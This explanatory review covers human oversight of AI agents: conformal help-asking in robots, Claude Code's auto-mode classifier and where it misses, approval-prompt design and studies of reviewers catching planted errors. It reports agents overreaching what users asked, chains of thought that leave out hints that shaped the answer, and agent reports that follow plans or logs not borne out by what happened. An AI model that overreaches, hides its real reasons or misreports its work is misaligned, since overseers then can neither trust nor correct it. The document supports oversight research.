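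Tasks with several steps need a different calibration, because each action affects the situations that follow. Ren and colleagues score a whole run by the lowest probability the model gave to the right action at any step. They then apply a single threshold at every step, and the target covers the complete run.

In a test where a real robot arm sorted toy food over several steps, the target success rate was 75%. KnowNo completed 74% of the tasks, compared with 38% when the robot never asked for help. It asked for help at 58% of the steps and in 92% of the trials. A rival method that added up the model's raw probabilities achieved similar results, but asked at 72% of the steps and in every trial. KnowNo needed less help, but someone still had to be available in almost every trial.

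A system with a weaker model requests human help more often. On a set of kitchen tasks, KnowNo requested help in 67% of cases with Google's PaLM-2L and in 86% with OpenAI's GPT-3.5. It reached the 85% planning target with both models, using more of the person's time to make up for GPT-3.5's less reliable choices.

### What the guarantee covers

The guarantee holds on average over new cases that resemble the calibration cases, so a target of 85% does not mean each decision has an 85% chance of being right. If the shop calibrates the assistant on lamp orders and then starts selling furniture, the guarantee no longer applies.

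The remaining 15% can include confident mistakes. If the wrong $70 refund had a probability of 0.90 and every other option fell below 0.20, the set would contain only that refund, and the assistant would pay it without a member of staff seeing it first. The guarantee limits how often this happens but not how much it costs, because it counts a $5 mistake and a $200 mistake equally. The cost rule accounts for the size of the mistake but, unlike conformal prediction, needs a realistic estimate of p.

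Ren and colleagues also assume that the system has described the scene correctly, that the robot can carry out the chosen action, and that the person answers correctly. Wrong answers reduce the success rate. Suppose the prediction set contains the right option in 85 of 100 cases, and 50 of those 85 depend on a person's choice. If the person chooses wrongly in 5 of the 50, the system completes 80 tasks and misses its target, even though the prediction sets contained the right option as often as promised.

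*Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) points out that there is no clear account of how such sets affect people's decisions compared with other ways of showing uncertainty. A reviewer who sees only $30 and $70 might choose faster, or might assume that one of the two must be right.

### Later versions of KnowNo

Much of the later work is about asking people less often. *ConformalNL2LTL* (2025), a system that translates instructions into formal logic, consults a second language model when the first one's prediction set has more than one option. It keeps only the options that appear in both sets, and asks a person only if several remain. The second model makes some questions to the person unnecessary, but it can remove the right option. If each set contains the right option 95% of the time, the guarantee that both contain it is only 90%.

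Wang, Vorobeychik and Kantaros (2025), in *CoFineLLM*, trained the model itself to produce smaller sets. They used Gemma3-1B, a small language model, in a simulated grid world with six actions and set a target of 95%. Before training, the model needed help at every step. Ordinary training on correct actions reduced this to 12.7% of steps. Adding a penalty when the set contained a wrong action beside the right one reduced it to 9.7% and raised the share of missions that needed no help from 41.2% to 49.8%. The penalty helped more at a target of 85%, where it cut the help rate from 3.7% to 1.0%, than at 96%, where the rate fell from 14.4% to 13.3%.

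Another weakness of KnowNo is that a robot may understand the instruction but be unable to carry it out. Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *When to Act, Ask, or Learn*, let the contents of the prediction set determine what kind of help to request:

- If one possible action remains, the robot carries it out.
- If several options remain, it asks a question in words.
- If only "none of the above" remains, it asks a person to take control and demonstrate the movement.

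The distinction matters because answering a question takes far less effort than steering a robot arm. On a cup-moving task, people intervened in an average of 6% of steps, compared with 10% when a person watched and decided when to step in, and 16% when the robot asked for help because several copies of its control program disagreed. On a block-insertion task, the rate was 5%, only slightly below the 6% for a person who watched. Yuan and colleagues counted each question as one step of intervention, so these percentages depend partly on how they valued people's time.

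Designers can also adjust the number of options at which a question goes to a person. *Prune 'n Predict* (2025) considers such a cut-off, with the model answering alone when the set is smaller. Lowering the cut-off sends more questions to a person and makes the model's remaining answers more accurate.

For agents that use tools, the set of options may be less informative than the risks in the run so far. Opoku and Banahene (2026), in *ToolChain-CRC*, give each step a risk score from 0 to 1 and combine the scores:

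risk of the run = 1 − (1−S₁)(1−S₂)…(1−Sₜ)

Three steps with risks of 0.05, 0.10 and 0.20 have a combined risk of 0.316. If the combined risk is above a threshold, the system stops, searches again or calls a person. The system sets the threshold using past runs. With 199 past runs and a target of 5%, it chooses the highest threshold at which it would have accepted no more than nine failed runs, because (1 + 9)/200 = 5%.

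This target limits the number of accepted runs that fail, as a share of all runs. If the system accepted only 20 of the 199 runs and nine of those failed, it would meet the target even though 45% of the accepted runs were wrong. The guarantee requires new runs to resemble the old ones. When tools or users change, Opoku and Banahene give more weight to past runs that are similar to the new ones, but warn that the threshold becomes fragile if there are few similar runs.

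*Beyond Aggregate Risk* (Rahman, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) sets separate thresholds for different parts of a tool call, because a single score for the whole action can hide a serious error in one part. In a refund, a wrong account number sends the money to a stranger, while an odd phrase in the message to the customer may do little harm. If the fields were averaged into one score, several harmless ones could conceal the wrong account number.

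### Handing over the hardest questions

A simpler signal is the length of the model's reasoning. Reasoning models write a long chain of thought before answering, and they tend to write more when a question is difficult. In *Fail Fast, or Ask*, Zellinger and Thomson (2025) therefore handed the questions with the longest chains to a human expert. To hand over 10% of questions, for example, they set the limit at the length that 10% of the chains exceeded.

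Qwen3 235B-A22B got about 3% of 500 of the hardest questions in the MATH problem set wrong. When it handed 7.5% of them to the expert, its error rate on the rest was 1% or slightly less. The expert received about 38 questions, including roughly 10 of the 14 the model would have got wrong, so the signal was good at picking out questions that needed the expert.

The signal worked less well for other models. DeepSeek R1's accuracy rose from 94% to about 96% when it handed over 7.5% of questions, and to 97% at 20%. OpenAI's o3 did not improve. Zellinger and Thomson suggest that OpenAI's methods for optimizing the reasoning may have weakened the link between length and difficulty. A designer would need to check the signal for each new model.

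Long reasoning also causes delay. Qwen3 took an average of 126 seconds per question, so the researchers put a faster model, Llama 3.1 405B, in front of it. Llama estimated the chance that its own answer was right. It answered if the chance was high, passed the question to Qwen3 if the chance was moderate, and sent the question straight to the expert if the chance was low, which the researchers call "failing fast".

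The table shows the results when Llama handled 60% of the questions without the reasoning model. Accuracy is averaged over hand-over rates from 0% to 20% and covers only the questions the AI answered.

| Reasoning model | Accuracy without Llama | Accuracy with Llama | Change in delay | Change in cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 96% | 91% | −36.5% | −45.8% |
| Qwen3 235B-A22B | 99% | 93% | −37.8% | −11.6% |
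| o3 | 96% | 91% | −23.2% | −24.9% |

The faster system made many more mistakes. Even when Llama answered only half the questions, the system had to hand 15–20% over to a person to get below the error rate that Qwen3 or DeepSeek R1 achieved with no human help. The time savings were also smaller than expected, because Llama answered the easy questions and the slow ones still went to the reasoning model.

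Zellinger and Thomson assume that the expert answers instantly and perfectly, and they leave the expert's time out of their delay and cost calculations. If each answer took five minutes, handing over 7.5% of questions would add 22.5 seconds to the average. The questions handed over would also be unusually hard, so the expert would make more errors than their normal rate. Zellinger and Thomson acknowledge this and suggest choosing experts for their accuracy on hard questions, since training a very large model to suit a particular expert seems impractical.

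### Sorting actions in Claude Code

Claude Code's auto mode, which Anthropic introduced in 2026, combines a list of safe actions with a second model that checks the rest. In the version that Anthropic describes, each tool call goes through up to three tiers:

1. **Safe tools and user settings.** Actions such as reading or searching files go ahead automatically, as do those that the user has chosen to allow. Auto mode suspends very broad permissions, such as one to run any command.
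2. **Edits inside the project.** Changes to files in the project folder also go ahead, because the user can inspect them through version control, which keeps a record of earlier versions.
3. **Everything else.** A separate model, the classifier, checks commands, web requests and changes outside the project before they take effect.

The first two tiers are consistent with the reasoning behind the cost rule but involve no calculation. Reading a file or making an edit that the user can reverse has a low L, so a review would rarely be worthwhile. Actions in the third tier have a higher L, and for these the classifier estimates whether the user would object.

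The classifier works in two stages. The first is a fast yes-or-no check that leans towards blocking. If that check flags the action, the model looks again and reasons step by step before deciding. The classifier sees the user's messages and the proposed tool calls, but not Claude's explanations, which might make a bad action seem reasonable. For example, if a user asks Claude to "clean up old branches" and it tries to delete branches on a shared server, the classifier should block the deletion. The request was vague, the deletion is irreversible, and the user may have meant only the copies on their own computer.

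When an action is blocked, Claude receives the reason and tries a safer approach. The system stops and returns to the user only after three blocks in a row or 20 in one session. If nobody can answer because the program is running without a user interface, the system ends the session.

Anthropic tested the classifier on 10,000 real tool calls by its employees and on 52 real actions that had gone beyond what the user wanted.

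| | Harmless actions blocked | Overreaching actions allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Fast check alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

The second stage greatly reduces unnecessary blocks but lets more bad actions through. If 10 out of 10,000 actions are dangerous, the second stage would prevent about 810 unnecessary blocks and allow about one more dangerous action. This tradeoff is good if the dangerous action would delete a test file, but perhaps not if it would delete a customer database. The 17% is also uncertain because it represents only about nine actions.

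In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the action as dangerous but wrongly classified it as authorized by the user. A user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) has not necessarily agreed to let Claude overwrite the project's history. Asking the user could settle such a case, but auto mode does not prompt them when the classifier approves the action. Anthropic considers auto mode an improvement for people who would otherwise skip all approvals, but not a replacement for careful human review of high-stakes systems.

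*NEXUS* (2026) describes a system that can send a single suspicious plan to the user. It combines fixed rules with a risk score based on features such as the plan's length and whether any step is irreversible. When exactly one critical rule applies, the system uses the score to decide whether to block the plan or ask the user to confirm it. Using the score in this way raised accuracy in choosing among four responses by 27.3 percentage points. The system still chose correctly in only about two thirds of the test cases, which came from a synthetic set of 428.

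## What the person is shown before deciding

When the refund assistant pauses, the reviewer may know little about the case beyond what is on the screen. To judge a proposed payment, they need to see the action, the assistant's reason for it, the evidence, the alternatives, the expected effect and whether the payment can be reversed.

A poor approval prompt for the lamp order might read:

> Issue a refund of $70? The customer received a damaged item, and our policy covers damaged items. Approve / Refuse

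Both statements in the reason are true, but neither helps the reviewer see that the amount is wrong. To find that out, they would have to open the order and the policy. A better prompt shows the relevant parts of both.

| Item | What the screen shows |
|---|---|
| Action | Refund $70 to the customer's card |
| Assistant's reason | The customer received a damaged item; the refund is the order total |
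| Evidence | Order: two lamps at $30 each, delivery $10. Customer: one lamp arrived broken. Policy: refund the damaged item; refund delivery only if the whole order was damaged |
| Alternatives | Refund $30; ask the customer; enter another amount |
| Expected effect | The customer gets back the full price of the order and keeps one working lamp |
| Reversible? | No, in practice |

The reviewer can now see that the assistant wants to refund two lamps when only one broke, and can select $30 instead. The shop's software should copy the evidence straight from its records. If the assistant summarized the order instead, it could repeat the same misreading in both the reason and the evidence.

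A choice between "approve" and "refuse" is often too narrow. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), 12 people worked with an agent that asked for approval before irreversible actions, and four of them wanted to propose an alternative. *Rationalize* (Dasgupta, Battula and colleagues, 2026) suggests letting people say which part of the reasoning is wrong, such as an assumption or missing evidence, but this idea has not been tested with users.

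A fuller prompt takes longer to read, so under the cost rule it must raise the catch rate or reduce wrongful overrides enough to justify the extra time.

### Finding mistakes in a written solution

A better layout helped people find errors in one experiment, reported in *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025). The experiment used step-by-step solutions to school mathematics problems. Most of the solutions contained a planted error, such as a wrong calculation or a missing step. The analysis covered 125 undergraduates, who each reviewed ten solutions in one of four formats and decided whether each solution was correct and, if not, which step was wrong.

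| Format | Correct verdicts | Wrong step identified | Average time per solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 73.5% | 66.1% | 64.7 seconds |
| Highlighted text, one step at a time | 80.6% | 79.3% | 59.5 seconds |
| Lines resembling program code | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60.1 seconds |
| Graph linking the quantities | 85.6% | 85.2% | 57.9 seconds |

People were significantly more accurate with each of the three interactive formats than with plain text, both in their verdicts and in identifying wrong steps. Verdict accuracy did not differ significantly among the interactive formats, and no two formats differed significantly in time. The paper reports the same overall test statistic for verdicts, wrong steps and time, which is probably a mistake, so the separate comparisons with plain text are better evidence.

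Nine of every ten solutions contained an error, so a student who marked all ten as wrong would have been right 90% of the time, beating the average for every format. Identifying the wrong step is a more convincing measure because students can't do it just by marking every solution wrong. The study also provides little evidence about wrongful overrides, since each student saw only one correct solution. A shop whose assistant is usually right would need to know how often a new layout leads staff to reject good payments.

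All the interactive formats placed a summary of the problem beside the solution and gave each quantity its own colour. Either feature could explain part of the improvement, so the results don't show that a graph is necessary. The simplest change to try in the refund prompt is to put the order next to the calculation.

### Checking work that an agent has done

The students had everything they needed on one page. An agent that searches the web leaves a much longer record, and its mistake may concern a page it never opened. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues studied this problem with Magentic-UI, an agent that uses a web browser and displays its plan, actions, summaries and screenshots.

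In the first study, 12 employees of a large technology company used the ordinary display. One task was to calculate how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes, and ten of the 12 attempts produced a wrong answer. In six attempts the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it, but only three participants noticed. In a food-ordering task, the agent added only two items to the cart in the browser but listed three in its log, and the participant believed the log.

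Their next study compared three ways of summarizing a finished task. A flowchart showed the agent's process, a text summary linked its statements to screenshots, and a checklist showed the requirements the agent had met and the assumptions it had made. Twelve people judged whether the agent's answers were correct.

| Summary | Accuracy on wrong answers | Accuracy on right answers | Average time |
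|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 391 seconds |
| Cited text | 52% | 83% | 390 seconds |
| Checklist | 65% | 100% | 525 seconds |

Each summary came with different tasks, so the tasks may explain some of these differences. When participants accepted a wrong answer, they often wrote that the agent's process seemed reasonable. The refund assistant's process would seem reasonable too, because its mistake is inside one of the steps, where a flowchart would not show it.

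Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues then linked the checklist to the full record and compared this new display with the ordinary one. Twelve new participants judged four answers with each display, half of them wrong. They judged 37 of 48 answers correctly (77.1%) with the new display and 35 of 48 (72.9%) with the ordinary one. The reported figures imply that they caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each display, so the small gain came entirely from accepting more right answers.

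The new display did make people faster at correctly rejecting an answer, which took an average of 230 seconds compared with 271 with the ordinary display. However, participants who accepted a wrong answer were more confident in it with the new display, at 4.82 on a seven-point scale compared with 3.64. A study of 12 people could easily miss a modest improvement in accuracy, but its results are no reason for a designer to assume there was one.

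The checklist's green ticks may have contributed to the false confidence. A tick appeared whenever the agent recorded a requirement as met, even if the agent was wrong. In the refund prompt, a tick beside "amount follows policy" would be useful only if something other than the assistant had checked the amount.

### Hippo and Criticality

Two other systems reorganize the model's reasoning so that people can follow and change it. Their studies mainly measured how people felt about the process or how well they explained their decisions.

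*Interactive Reasoning* (Pang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes Hippo, which turns a chain of thought into a tree of topics. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 writes the chain, and GPT-4o divides it into topics and subtopics. GPT-4o also marks places where the user's preferences or circumstances matter, such as their budget for a trip. Hippo pauses there and asks for an answer. Users can edit or prune the tree before DeepSeek-R1 writes its response. An early version paused at every topic, which required too much attention.

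Sixteen people used both Hippo and a plain-text version that they could also edit. They considered moral dilemmas, such as whether to take over the finances of parents who no longer manage them well. They rated several statements from 1 to 7.

| Rating | Editable text | Hippo | Significant difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control over the reasoning | 4.19 | 5.75 | Yes |
| Making sense of the topics | 5.19 | 6.44 | Yes |
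| Awareness of assumptions | 4.69 | 6.25 | Yes |
| Confidence in their own decision | 5.06 | 6.06 | Yes |
| Satisfaction with the response | 5.50 | 6.06 | No |
| Caution when reading the response | 3.56 | 4.31 | No |

Both Hippo and the plain-text version allowed editing, so being able to edit cannot explain why Hippo gave people a stronger sense of control. One participant knew they could edit the plain text but did not know where to start. Even in Hippo, participants rarely changed anything unless the system asked them a question.

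Pang and colleagues write that Hippo lets users quickly identify and interrupt incorrect output. Their study did not measure this. It contained no planted errors, and its dilemmas had no agreed right answers, so the share of errors that users caught could not be calculated. The increase in confidence could therefore be good or bad. Seven participants became more cautious about the final response with Hippo, and seven became less cautious.

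*Criticality* (Chang, Srinivasan and Palani, 2026) presents a system for people who make decisions using long reports. The system organizes the reasoning by a framework for teaching critical thinking. It starts with the purpose and the main questions, then sets out assumptions, points of view and concepts, compares the options, and ends with conclusions and their implications. The user can correct each part before the system writes the next.

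For each assumption, point of view, conclusion or implication, Criticality finds relevant passages in the report. It labels each passage on a five-level scale from strong support to strong contradiction. If it finds contradicting evidence or too little support, it switches the claim off and leaves it out of later reasoning. The user can read the passages and switch the claim back on. For example, a student might keep an assumption about how quickly he can learn a skill, because the report describes workers in general and he knows his own situation.

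Thirteen people made one decision with Criticality and another with ChatGPT 5 Pro. They often preferred Criticality, and raters who did not know which system a participant had used judged the rationales written with Criticality to be better. These ratings are stronger evidence of quality than the participants' own impressions, but they don't measure how many false claims people caught. The two systems also differed in many ways besides the layout.

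The refund prompt could use contradicting evidence, as Criticality does. A $70 refund is based on the assumption that the whole order was damaged. If the prompt listed that assumption beside the customer's message about one broken lamp, the reviewer could see the conflict without repeating the calculation.

*Understanding the Effects of AI-Assisted Critical Thinking on Human-AI Decision Making* describes a 2026 study of house-price predictions in which an AI pointed out possible flaws in the person's own argument. This method led to less over-reliance on AI than ordinary AI advice did, but it required more mental effort.

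### Whether the stated reason is the real one

The explanation shown to a reviewer can influence their decision whether or not it influenced the assistant. In an online experiment with 68 people, *Seeing the Reasoning* found that correct explanations and confident wording made people more likely to follow an AI's advice, while uncertain wording made them less likely to. Whether the explanation appeared immediately, after a delay or only on request made no significant difference.

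A stated reason is faithful if it reflects what led the model to its choice. If the assistant proposes $70 because the customer threatened to leave a bad review, but mentions only the damaged item, its stated reason sounds plausible but is unfaithful.

Researchers can test for this by asking a model the same question with and without a hint, such as a note suggesting that the answer is B. If the hint makes the model switch to B, they check whether the chain of thought mentions the hint. The shop could similarly give the assistant two versions of one case, one with a calm message and one with an angry message. If the proposed refund rises from $30 to $70 and the reason still mentions only the policy, the assistant has left out something that affected its choice.

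Another test changes or removes part of the chain of thought. If the answer stays the same, the model probably did not depend on that part. The result is not conclusive, because the model may be able to reach the same answer in another way.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues gave reasoning models hints and checked whether the chain of thought mentioned them. In many of their tests, it did so in fewer than 20% of the cases where the model had used the hint. They tested models from early 2025 and before, so the rate may differ for current ones. A reviewer therefore cannot assume that the written reasoning includes everything that influenced the answer. The written reasoning can still have an effect, since a model continues from the text it has already produced.

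Pang and colleagues cite this study when they discuss Hippo's limitations. Hippo highlights the parts of the tree that relate to each sentence of the response, but it finds them by comparing meanings. A highlighted part may therefore be similar in meaning to the sentence without having caused the model to write it.

### Reports of what an agent did

An agent's account of its actions is easier to check than its account of its reasons, because software logs the actions separately. In *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026) compared programming agents' final reports with the logs of 5,851 real sessions, mostly with Claude Code, which contained 355,942 actions. The reports mentioned about one action in eleven, and a language model that read only a report could reconstruct roughly a fifth of the log.

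Much of this omission may be ordinary summarizing. The researchers matched each statement to at most one action, so "I ran the tests" would count as reporting only one test command even if the AI had run ten. A report that listed every command would be hard to read. More worryingly, reports on sessions that later needed human correction did not mention a larger share of the actions than other reports did.

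Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also measured whether a report was closer to the agent's plan or to its actions:

score = share of the report that matches the plan − share that matches the log

Both shares count only steps that appear in the same order. Suppose the refund assistant plans to check the policy, calculate the amount and issue the refund. It instead looks up the order, calculates the amount and issues the refund, but its report repeats the plan. All three reported steps match the plan and two match the log, so the score is 1 − 2/3 = 1/3. A positive score means the report is closer to the plan than to the log.

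Although reports did not generally match the plan better than they matched the log across all sessions, they moved towards the plan as the agent's actions departed from it. This is when a reviewer most needs an accurate account. Someone who approves a payment because the assistant reports that it checked the policy should be able to see that check in the log.

Using another model to verify the report may not solve the problem. The researchers judged 99 of the agents' statements by hand and found that the log did not support 63 of them. Their checker model had accepted 37 of those 63, which shows that it was too lenient, and the researchers drew no conclusions from its verdicts. They had chosen the statements to cover each kind of verdict from the checker, so the sample does not measure how often agents make unsupported statements in general.

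### Checking the action instead of the reason

A reviewer can often judge an action without knowing why the system chose it. The $70 refund conflicts with the order, the customer's message and the policy, regardless of why the assistant proposed it. The classifier in Claude Code's auto mode already works without Claude's explanations. An approval prompt could put the action, evidence and effect first, followed by the assistant's reason.

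Human review works only if the reviewer can see what the action will actually do. In the food order, the participant who trusted the agent's log had the wrong number of items in the cart. For a payment, the amount and recipient should come from the payment system, not the assistant. For a command that deletes files, software could list the affected files before anyone approves it.

It is harder to check whether the system has missed something. In the last of Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' studies, one participant said they could check individual facts but not whether the agent had searched thoroughly. Participants in the earlier comparison of summaries wanted to know what the agent had looked for and failed to find. For example, if the assistant could not open the customer's photo of the broken lamp, the refund prompt should include that fact.

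The assistant's real reason for proposing a refund also matters when the shop decides whether to trust it with future cases. Suppose it proposes the correct $30 only because the last lamp refund was $30. The reviewer should approve that payment, but many similar approvals would be poor evidence that the assistant can be trusted to pay refunds on its own. To test whether it follows the policy, the shop could change the prices and damage in old cases and see whether the proposed refunds change correctly.

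## How well people catch errors when they approve many actions

Even a good approval prompt works only if someone reads it. Suppose the refund assistant now gets only one payment in 200 wrong, and an employee reviews 40 payments a day. About one wrong payment will come up each week. The rest of the time, approving without reading has the same result as checking carefully, and it is quicker. If the employee approves a $70 refund that should have been $30, they may never find out, because an overpaid customer has little reason to complain.

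The employee also hasn't done the work they are judging. Someone who calculates refunds all day has the delivery rule fresh in mind and may notice at once that $70 is the price of the whole order, while someone who only approves refunds may not. Psychologists and engineers studied these difficulties in factories and aircraft decades before language models existed.

### The ironies of automation

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is mainly about industrial plants where automatic controls ran the process. Designers often thought operators were unreliable and tried to remove them from the system, but left them whatever tasks the designers could not automate. The operator's job became watching the machine and taking over when it failed.

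Citing earlier vigilance experiments, Bainbridge wrote that even a highly motivated person cannot pay attention for more than about half an hour to a display where very little happens. Some plants made operators keep a log to hold their attention, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Similarly, an approval prompt forces reviewers to respond, but they can do so without taking in what it shows.

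Taking over is difficult because skills fade without practice. An experienced operator who has spent months monitoring may have lost much of their skill, and has to step in just when the process is behaving strangely. They also lack a sense of what the process has been doing. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might arrive a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for the process, whereas a person who answers an approval prompt may give it only a few seconds.

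Researchers call this the out-of-the-loop performance problem. People who supervise an automated system lose the skill and situational awareness they need to step in. Bainbridge also reported a concern that the operators of her time relied on skills they had learned by running plants by hand, which later operators would not have. The same could happen in the shop once nobody on the staff has ever calculated a refund.

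Bainbridge's most basic objection is that a company installs a computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, then asks the operator to check those decisions. If the computer weighs more factors and works faster, the operator can judge only whether the result looks acceptable. She called this "an impossible task". Her view is too pessimistic for refunds, since anyone with the order and the policy can check that $30 is right, but it is closer to the truth when an agent proposes a command affecting hundreds of files.

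An approval prompt avoids one of the problems in the plants Bainbridge described, because the system waits for an answer. Reviewers can take as long as they need, so her estimate that people can watch a display attentively for only about half an hour does not directly apply. Whether reviewers use that time is an empirical question.

### Automation bias in experiments

A person who accepts a wrong suggestion may have found the task too hard, so to show automation bias, an experiment needs a group that does the same task without the machine. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) included such a group in *To Trust or to Think*. They showed 199 people pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting, low-carbohydrate one. Most participants received suggestions from a simulated AI, some of which were wrong. They tended to follow the wrong suggestions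 in cases where they would have decided better without help.

Explanations did not solve the problem. Buçinca and colleagues argue that people rarely study each explanation and form a general impression of how competent the system is. Some earlier studies found that the mere presence of an explanation increased trust. The "assistant's reason" in the refund prompt could therefore make staff more willing to approve $70, regardless of its content.

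Programmers can be just as trusting of an agent's finished code. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people six Python tasks each. The agent wrote correct code in two tasks, made an error that caused the supplied tests to fail in two, and made a silent error that the tests missed in two. The instructions warned participants that the tests covered only basic functions, but participants fixed only 28 (39%) of the 71 silent errors for which the researchers had a result.

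Participants rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 cases where they missed the error, so asking reviewers how sure they are would be a poor way to find bad approvals. The time they spent was a better guide, averaging 10.8 minutes on tasks where they dealt with the error and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they did not, although some of the extra time must have gone into the repair itself.

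Attention also seemed to fade quickly after a visible failure. Participants caught 12 of 24 silent errors that came straight after a task with failing tests, but only 1 of 11 when one task with correct code came in between. These numbers are small and come from only 18 people, but the difference remained after Dissanayake and colleagues adjusted for task difficulty. If one correct result is enough to make people relax, an employee who has just approved 199 correct refunds will find it hard to notice an error in the next refund.

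### Anthropic's test of approval prompts

The largest test of approval prompts comes from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Through a research vendor, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study in a specially built environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the text of one approval prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did not run anything dangerous. Anthropic compared the testers' answers with those of auto mode's classifier, the second model that checks risky actions, on the same commands.

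The testers refused 143 of the commands, a catch rate of 13.6%. The classifier blocked 937, or 89%. Anthropic also reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that testers approved, while testers refused only 6 that the classifier allowed. The other figures in the table follow from these.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
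| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The table also roughly shows how much human review would add to the classifier. Of the 116 commands the classifier allowed, testers refused 6, or about 5%. If testers like these had reviewed everything the classifier allowed, the two together would have stopped 943 commands, compared with 937 for the classifier alone.

The human catch rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's stayed level. Fatigue may well explain the drop, but Anthropic does not report whether the number of prompts each tester saw before the dangerous one was random. If hasty testers got through more prompts, some of the drop would be due to differences between testers rather than changes in their attention.

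### How far the result applies to real work

Anthropic sells Claude Code, so it has a commercial reason to want fewer interruptions. It reports that business customers who use auto mode complete about 25% more proposed code changes. A week after publishing the study, it made auto mode the default for new sessions on several plans. This doesn't make the figures wrong, but an outside group should repeat the experiment. Willison (2026) accepts in a blog post, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, that constant approval prompts do not keep people safe. He also notes that 11% of the dangerous commands got past the classifier, and asks for more independent confirmation of Anthropic's separate claims about attacks that hide instructions in material the agent reads.

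The testers were not working on their own code, so they had little to lose. A programmer who would never let an agent delete their own database might not care if it deleted a practice one. So 13.6% is probably too low an estimate for people protecting something they value, but the study cannot show by how much.

Each tester also saw only one dangerous command. With more than a thousand testers, the group average is precise to within about two percentage points, but it shows little about individuals. The same average could result if one tester in seven read every prompt or if every tester read about one prompt in seven. An employer could find careful reviewers only in the first case.

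Anthropic does not report how many harmless commands the testers refused or the classifier blocked in this study, so the catch rates are hard to interpret. The classifier's earlier rate of 0.4% came from a different set of actions.

### What approval rates reveal

Anthropic reports that, in normal use, users accept 97% of Claude Code's approval prompts but reject 39% of the plans Claude presents before starting work. The company takes this as a sign that people examine plans more carefully and often approve single actions by reflex.

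Like the earlier figure of 93%, the acceptance rate alone cannot establish that, because most of the commands may be harmless. People also have many more reasons to reject a plan than a command. They may reject a sound plan because they prefer another approach or have changed their mind, but few people care how an agent lists the files in a folder. Neither rate measures how many errors people catch, because nobody has counted the errors.

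People's settings are better evidence that they find the prompts tiresome. As of June 2026, 62% of users had turned off all the prompts at some point or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with the prompts off. Nearly half of command-line users of Claude Code had written a rule that let some shell commands run without asking, and most of those rules were broad enough to allow almost anything.

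*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of trouble with agents and files, and found that weak user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the prompt gave the user too little information, and a few reports involved both problems. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the script contains, which a more attentive user would not have caught from the prompt alone.

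People who switch off approval prompts may still be supervising the agent. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites usage data in which experienced Claude Code users both approved actions automatically and interrupted the agent more often. These users may have moved from approving each action to monitoring the work, which could be a sensible use of their attention if they interrupt in time.

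Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This supports the experiment only weakly, because users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work, and a model graded the harm. The percentages also depend on how many harmless sessions the safety systems flagged in each mode.

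Anthropic still advises people to personally review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure (the live systems a business runs on). The advice makes sense if people pay more attention to a few important prompts than to a long series of routine ones. Anthropic's study did not test whether they do, since no group saw only important prompts.

### A smaller test with everyday tasks

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) comes closer to testing it. In the experiment, 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and shopping. Of its 18 actions, 11 were necessary for the tasks and seven went beyond them, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 pass to an airport lounge.

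One group decided whether to approve each action. For a second group, a model allowed eight actions without asking and asked the person about the other ten, including all seven that went too far. A third group wrote rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data.

| | Approved every action | Model chose the prompts | Wrote their own rules |
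|---|---|---|---|
| People | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Average prompts per person | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Overreaching actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |

People who saw fewer prompts did not block more of the overreaching actions. This is only weak evidence against the idea that fewer prompts improve attention, because the people who answered all 18 spent less than two and a half minutes on them in total, which is hardly long enough to get tired.

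The third group did worst, although its members had thought about their rules beforehand. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed most of the decisions until the prompts arrived. They then approved 67% of the overreaching actions, compared with 40% among people who approved everything one by one. Perhaps setting rules made them feel they had already dealt with the risk. Yan recruited some of this group later than the others, so the comparison was not fully random.

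The 59.6% is more than four times the catch rate in Anthropic's study, but the two figures measure somewhat different things. Calling the airport to confirm a flight counted as overreach, and 30 of the 34 people asked to approve each action allowed it, probably because they saw no harm. Only seven of them let the assistant announce their trip publicly. Excluding the phone call, the group blocked about 68% of the overreaching actions.

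The next table sets these results beside Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' last study, described earlier, in which people checked an agent's answers.

| What people reviewed | How often it was wrong | Errors caught |
|---|---|---|
| Commands in a coding session | One planted command per session | 14% |
| Code that had passed its tests | Hidden errors in two tasks out of six | 39% |
| Answers from a web-browsing agent | Half of the answers | 54% |
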